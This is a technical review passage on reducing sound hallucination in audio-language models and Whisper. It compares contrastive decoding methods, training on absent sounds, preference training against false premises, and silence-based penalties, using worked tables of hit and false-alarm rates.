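A remedy that targets one possible cause of hallucination also tests whether that cause contributes to it. If a model reports fewer nonexistent sounds after researchers subtract its language prior, the prior was probably part of the cause. This inference requires caution because a remedy can also lower the hallucination rate by making a model answer "no" or refuse more often. Steering a model's internal states and masking the audio it attends to have given mixed results. Other remedies change how the model selects words or train it further.

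### Subtracting the language prior

Contrastive decoding chooses each word by comparing two sets of scores. In *Reducing Object Hallucination in Large Audio-Language Models via Audio-Aware Decoding*, the model processes the same question twice, once with the recording and once with silence of the same length. At each step, Audio-Aware Decoding (AAD) calculates

new score = γ × score with audio − δ × score without audio

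These scores are the raw numbers that the model converts into probabilities. The weights γ and δ set the strength of the contrast. In the original method, γ is 1 + α and δ is α, so α controls both. The table shows an invented example with α = 1, which makes γ = 2 and δ = 1. The clip contains only a doorbell, and the question is whether there is a cat.

| | "Yes" | "No" | Probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
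| With audio | 2.0 | 1.5 | 62% |
| Without audio | 2.2 | 0.8 | 80% |
| Contrast | 2 × 2.0 − 2.2 = 1.8 | 2 × 1.5 − 0.8 = 2.2 | 40% |

The recording reduces the lead of "yes" over "no" from 1.4 to 0.5, which is not enough to change the answer. The contrast amplifies that reduction, and the answer becomes "no".

For a yes-or-no question, AAD works like a movable threshold. With these weights, the model answers "yes" only if the lead of "yes" over "no" with the audio is more than half the lead without it. If the lead without audio were the same for every question, AAD would make the model more cautious but no better at telling present sounds from absent ones. It can improve that ability only where the lead without audio differs between questions.

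The researchers tested AAD on the presence questions that Kuan and colleagues wrote in 2024. With α = 0.5, F1 for the answer "no" rose by between 0.046 and 0.428, depending on the model and the choice of absent sounds. Accuracy on Clotho-AQA, a set of ordinary questions about recordings, rose by between 5.4 and 10.3 points.

These gains include the effect of an added instruction to focus on the audio. For SALMONN-7B on random absent sounds, the instruction alone raised F1 from 0.233 to 0.564, and AAD with α = 1 raised it further to 0.737. The next table therefore compares the instruction alone with the instruction plus AAD at α = 1. Its rates and sensitivity are calculated from the published accuracy and F1.

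| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Sensitivity d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Random absent sounds* | | | |
| Qwen2-Audio | 92% → 86% | 73% → 33% | 0.8 → 1.5 |
| SALMONN-7B | 98% → 92% | 60% → 37% | 1.7 → 1.8 |
| SALMONN-13B | 99% → 97% | 63% → 48% | 1.9 → 2.0 |
| *Adversarial absent sounds* | | | |
| Qwen2-Audio | 73% → 50% | 79% → 58% | −0.2 → −0.2 |
| SALMONN-7B | 79% → 53% | 77% → 57% | 0.1 → −0.1 |
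| SALMONN-13B | 88% → 76% | 84% → 73% | 0.2 → 0.1 |

On random sounds, Qwen2-Audio became much better at telling present sounds from absent ones, while the two SALMONN models mostly became more cautious. On adversarial sounds, which often accompany the other sounds in the clip, sensitivity improved for none of the three. F1 rose there because the models said "no" more often, and they lost about as many correct "yes" answers as they avoided false ones. (The hit rates differ between the two halves of the table, so the sets may not ask about the same present sounds.)

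A likely reason is that AAD can subtract only what the model expects without the recording. When silence replaces a clip of traffic, the model has no sign of traffic to make it expect a car horn, so AAD can't subtract that expectation. The results suggest that the wording of the question causes some of the false "yes" answers, but they provide little evidence about guesses based on the rest of the scene.

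### Four decoding methods on open questions

Soi and colleagues compared AAD with three other contrastive methods, each of which subtracts something different. They used *MISHAP-Bench*, where a judge decides whether each open-ended answer keeps to the evidence.

| Method | Scores that it subtracts | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| AAD | From a run with no audio | At every step |
| Visual Contrastive Decoding (VCD), from image models | From a run with the recording buried in noise | At every step, but only among words at least a tenth as probable as the top word |
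| Minimal Test-Time Intervention (MTI), from text models | From a run with the added instruction "Ignore Audio" | Only when the model is uncertain |
| Decoding by Contrasting Layers (DoLa), from text models | From an earlier layer in the same run | As for VCD |

The next table gives the overall hallucination rates.

| | No remedy | AAD | VCD | MTI | DoLa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 53.6% | 49.0% | 48.3% | 55.3% | 53.9% |
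| Qwen2.5-Omni | 36.1% | 35.9% | 38.3% | 35.7% | 38.5% |
| Kimi-Audio | 50.5% | 32.8% | 49.3% | 51.3% | 45.9% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 64.2% | 48.9% | 61.2% | 66.2% | 66.7% |
| Step-Audio 2 mini | 71.8% | 68.5% | 67.4% | 74.2% | 66.7% |
| MiMo-Audio | 74.8% | 56.0% | 74.5% | 75.3% | 76.7% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 63.6% | 54.3% | 64.4% | 63.6% | 62.4% |
| Covo-Audio | 61.3% | 43.6% | 61.9% | 68.3% | 60.1% |

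AAD lowered the rate for all eight models, by 11 points on average, while none of the other methods changed the average by more than 2 points. The effect on Qwen2.5-Omni was close to zero because gains and losses cancelled out. For questions about the contents of the clip, its rate fell from 37.2 to 25.2 per cent on speech but rose from 50.6 to 64.4 per cent on environmental sound.

Soi and colleagues suggest that VCD helped less with music and environmental sound because the noise altered the acoustic cues without separating real evidence from plausible alternatives. Their settings make this doubtful. The noisy version keeps about 0.5 per cent of the recording's amplitude and adds noise at full strength, so the noise is at least 45 decibels stronger than the signal and hardly any cues remain. VCD's rule excluding improbable words may matter more. If "yes" has a probability of 0.95 and "no"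 has 0.05, "no" falls below a tenth of the top word's probability and is excluded whatever the subtraction gives, so VCD can't change the model's most confident answers.

MTI has a similar limitation, which Soi and colleagues acknowledge. It intervenes only when the model is uncertain, but a model can be certain of a sound that isn't there. MTI measures uncertainty as entropy and requires a value above 1. A choice between two words, such as "yes" and "no", has an entropy of at most 0.69 in natural units, or 1 in bits, so MTI would never intervene in one. It made hallucination worse in every model on questions that add or alter a sound. DoLa doesn't change the audio. It compares two layers that have both already processed the recording, so the difference between them doesn't necessarily separate the effect of the sound from the effect of the model's prior.

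AAD's advantage may not come entirely from the subtraction. Its runs included the instruction to focus on the audio, which the other methods apparently lacked, and the comparison has no run with the instruction alone. AAD also reduced errors that don't depend on hearing. Kimi-Audio's error rate on questions that cite an invented source fell from 56.0 to 28.3 per cent, although a recording can't show whether a source such as the "Mridangam Rhythm Atlas" exists. Subtracting the text-only scores may have weakened the model's tendency to accept the question's claims. That would still suggest that the language prior contributes to the errors, but it would not show that the model made better use of the sound.

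### Corrected refusals and confident errors

In *How Contrastive Decoding Enhances Large Audio Language Models*, Lin, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested the same four methods on multiple-choice benchmarks and found nearly the opposite ranking of models by improvement. Qwen2.5-Omni gained the most from AAD, which raised its accuracy from 69.6 to 82.7 per cent on SAKURA and from 45.1 to 54.3 per cent on MMAR. Audio Flamingo 3, which improved by 15 points on *MISHAP-Bench*, fell from 75.0 to 73.9 per cent on MMAU.

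To explain the differences between models, they sorted the wrong answers by type. The table shows how often contrastive decoding corrected each type for Qwen2.5-Omni, averaged over AAD and the method with added noise.

| Type of wrong answer | Share corrected |
|---|---|
| Claims that there is no audio | 41.2% |
| Guesses and refusals | 34.2% |
| Wrong answers with specific reasons | 22.8% |
| Bare wrong assertions | 19.1% |

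The first two types made up about two-thirds of Qwen2.5-Omni's errors. Bare assertions made up 99.5 per cent of Audio Flamingo 3's errors, so the method had little to correct.

The first words of the answers suggest why AAD helps. Without audio, "Hmm" or "Sorry" was very often among Qwen2.5-Omni's ten most likely first words. AAD subtracts those scores, which makes a hesitant opening less likely, so the model answers instead of declining. Among errors where the model had denied receiving any audio, AAD corrected 56.0 per cent when the first word changed and 10.5 per cent when it didn't.

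Some of these corrections are luck, since a model that guesses instead of refusing will sometimes be right. Still, the analysis probably explains why Qwen2.5-Omni did so well on multiple-choice questions and so poorly on *MISHAP-Bench*. When a question assumes a cat that isn't in the clip, "Sorry, I can't tell" is a grounded answer, but AAD suppresses it. If a model rarely refuses, its text-only run is more likely to answer as if the cat were there, and AAD suppresses that answer instead. Counting refusals on *MISHAP-Bench* before and after AAD would test this explanation.

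Lin and colleagues recommend checking a model's errors on a small sample before using these methods, because AAD runs the model twice for every word. The type of question also matters, because a refusal that is an error on one test can be the best answer on another.

### Training on sounds that are absent

Ordinary captions describe the sounds in a clip and almost never mention absent ones. In *Teaching Audio-Aware Large Language Models What Does Not Hear*, Kuan and Lee (2025) trained a model on absent sounds as well, using a method called LISTEN (unrelated to the emotion benchmark of the same name). They gave a text model, Llama-3.1-8B, the caption of each clip and asked it to describe the sounds that were present or list some that were absent. For a caption about a woman talking while water pours, it listed a passing car, birdsong and a barking dog as absent. They then replaced the caption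 with the recording and trained an adapter so that the same text model would produce the same response, keeping the encoder and the language model frozen.

The main comparison used equal numbers of training examples. The hit and false-alarm rates are calculated from the published results on presence questions.

| Training examples | Accuracy | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
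| Present sounds only | 66.3% | 91% | 59% | 1.1 |
| Half present, half absent | 77.5% | 91% | 36% | 1.7 |

False alarms fell by more than a third while the hit rate stayed the same, so the model became better at telling present sounds from absent ones. This is stronger evidence of improvement than most of the AAD results. Because the language model was frozen, the gain must have come from how the adapter presents the sound to it.

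The result depended heavily on which model wrote the examples. When Gemini-1.5-Pro wrote them, adding absent sounds raised accuracy only from 50.4 to 52.6 per cent. According to Kuan and Lee, self-written examples worked better because they matched the language model's own style. A list of absent sounds based on a caption can include a sound that is in the recording but missing from the caption, which would teach the model to deny a real sound. This probably did little harm here, since the hit rate stayed steady.

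### Training against false premises

*Audio Hallucination Attacks* tested two remedies on Qwen2.5-Omni. The simpler one added "Let's think step by step" to each question. The other trained the model on AHA-Guard, a new set of 120,000 response pairs, each with one grounded response and one ungrounded. The training used direct preference optimisation, which makes the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one. The table shows how often the model accepted an absent sound.

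| | No remedy | Step by step | AHA-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| *No spoken remark* | | | |
| Direct question, random sound | 23.58% | 13.56% | 13.88% |
| Direct question, plausible sound | 28.32% | 21.59% | 33.16% |
| Presupposing question, random sound | 68.74% | 82.90% | 39.01% |
| Presupposing question, plausible sound | 79.19% | 86.87% | 40.24% |
| *After a false spoken remark* | | | |
| Presupposing question, random sound | 59.59% | 72.16% | 40.62% |
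| Presupposing question, plausible sound | 96.71% | 97.29% | 86.63% |

Step-by-step prompting improved answers to direct questions about whether a sound was present, but worsened answers to questions that presupposed the sound. For a recording with no mooing, a model asked whether a cow is mooing can reason its way to "no". If it is asked how many times the cow moos, it can assume the mooing is there and reason about the count, so more reasoning produces more detail about the absent sound.

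AHA-Guard roughly halved the model's acceptance of plausible false premises, which suggests that the model had learned to go along with such questions and could partly unlearn the habit. But AHA-Guard slightly raised acceptance of plausible but absent sounds on direct questions, from 28.32 to 33.16 per cent, so learning to object to a premise evidently didn't make the model better at detecting whether a plausible sound was present. AHA-Guard also gave little protection when a voice in the recording had mentioned the sound.

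The researchers included questions about real sounds in the training data so that the model wouldn't learn to deny everything, and they conclude that AHA-Guard introduced no bias towards rejection. The published results don't establish this, because they cover only absent sounds. The rise on direct questions is some evidence against a general tendency to say "no", but the model could still have learned to reject the premises of "how many" and "when" questions, whether true or false. Asking those questions about sounds that are present would show whether it did.

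### Penalising claims that survive silence

In October 2026, Chaubey, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *ATTEST*, turned the masking experiment into a training signal. Their models list the sounds in a long recording with a start and end time for each. During training, the researchers silence several stretches of the recording at random and run the model on the edited version. They then compare the two lists within each silenced stretch. A claim about the original recording receives the penalty

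−(overlap in time × similarity in meaning)

for the closest matching claim about the silenced version. Both factors run from 0 to 1. Suppose the model reports a bark from second 4 to second 5. If it reports the same bark at the same time after that stretch has gone silent, the penalty is −1. If it reports the bark from 4.5 to 5.5 seconds, the two spans share half a second out of a combined 1.5, so the penalty is −0.33. If it reports nothing there, the penalty is zero.

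The penalty applies to claims that don't depend on the audio, even correct ones, so a lucky guess about a real bark gets the same penalty as an invented sound. Separate rewards encourage the model to agree with the labelled sounds and to attend to the time span given in each claim.

Chaubey and colleagues tested the method on EgoSCAPE, their set of 700 recordings from first-person videos, each up to five minutes long. They counted a claimed sound as hallucinated if it matched no label and an automatic scoring model gave it a low score for similarity to the audio.

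| Qwen2.5-Omni | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| No further training | 48.2% |
| Training on labelled examples | 47.2% |
| Reinforcement learning with the reward for correct labels only | 38.2% |
| ATTEST without the silence penalty | 37.2% |
| Full ATTEST | 30.5% |
| TimePro-RL, a rival method that adds time markers to the audio | 31.3% |

Removing the penalty raised the hallucination rate by 6.7 points and lowered the score for accurate captions from 0.427 to 0.405, so the penalty didn't work simply by making the model report less. This supports the view that some hallucinations come from expectations that persist without the sound. However, TimePro-RL reached nearly the same hallucination rate by other means, but it lowered accuracy on MMAR from 63.2 to 61.0 per cent, while ATTEST raised it to 64.4.

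### Teaching Whisper when to write nothing

Whisper's invention of phrases over silence is a simpler form of the same problem. An obvious remedy is to train it on recordings without speech, paired with empty transcripts. Zolkepli examined a Malay version of Whisper trained partly on such recordings. The Malay version wrote words for 16.7 per cent of the room-tone clips, compared with 61.9 per cent for Whisper large-v3, and for 9.3 per cent of other non-speech sounds, compared with 89.9 per cent.

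The same model recovered only 41.1 per cent of phrases that someone really spoke, compared with 69.8 per cent for large-v3. It also wrote nothing for 58.0 per cent of clips that contained repeated speech. Zolkepli concludes that it had learned to write less text in general instead of learning to detect silence. The results fit that explanation, but this model alone can't prove it, because its developers had also specialised it in Malay and it made severe errors in most other languages. They had built it from turbo, a version of Whisper with a smaller decoder, so large-v3 isn't an exact baseline.

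To reduce hallucination, Zolkepli collected 40,891 phrases that Whisper tends to invent, in 100 languages, and synthesised spoken recordings of them. In training, "thank you for watching" is then the wrong output for music and the right output for a clip where a voice says those words. The model can't fit both kinds of example by making the phrase more or less likely for every clip, so it has to use the sound. In the terms of Ahmed and colleagues' proof, the recording now carries a good deal of information about the answer, and a model that ignores it has a higher training loss.

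The best evidence comes from 33 pairs of models that differed only in whether their training included the spoken phrases. Adding the phrases reduced invented words on real recordings without voices in 31 pairs and improved the recovery of spoken phrases in 32. Both measures improved in all 30 pairs that kept their accuracy in English.

| | Large-v3 | Best retrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Words written over room tone | 61.9% | 2.4% |
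| Words written over real recordings without voices | 99.9% | 47.8% |
| Spoken phrases recovered | 69.8% | 82.7% |

The room-tone result is imprecise because the test has only 42 clips, so 2.4 per cent is a single clip. On real recordings, the best model still invented words in nearly half the clips. Those clips were chosen because a model had failed on them, so almost any change to the model would lower the rate somewhat. The recovered phrases are synthetic speech, like the training examples, and the gain may be smaller for human voices. None of these problems explains the consistent advantage within the matched pairs.

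Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala take a different approach and project out part of Whisper's internal representation that they associate with hallucination. For a single direction u of length 1, projection replaces an internal vector h with

h − (h · u)u

which removes everything in h that lies along u and leaves the rest. This avoids retraining the whole model on a new set of recordings. The risk is similar to that of training only on non-speech. If a real "thank you" and an invented one both use the direction u, the projection weakens both. Zolkepli's spoken phrases would be a good test of how much real speech the method loses.

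### Fewer inventions and more missed sounds

The trade-off that Zolkepli found between versions of Whisper also appears within a single model as the contrast in Audio-Aware Decoding gets stronger. The table gives the results for Qwen2-Audio on random absent sounds, with rates calculated from the published figures.

| α | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no contrast) | 92% | 73% | 0.8 |
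| 0.5 | 92% | 51% | 1.4 |
| 1.0 | 86% | 33% | 1.5 |
| 1.5 | 76% | 23% | 1.5 |
| 2.0 | 63% | 15% | 1.4 |

Raising α to 0.5 reduces false alarms with almost no increase in missed sounds. Beyond α = 1, sensitivity stops improving, and the model avoids more false alarms only by missing more real sounds. LISTEN and the spoken phrases, which both trained the model on matched examples of presence and absence, reduced inventions without making it miss more real sounds, so the trade-off isn't inevitable. On open questions, a model can also avoid inventions by refusing to answer. Someone who wants as few false alarms as possible from Qwen2-Audio can set α to 2, but the model will then miss more than a third of the sounds present.
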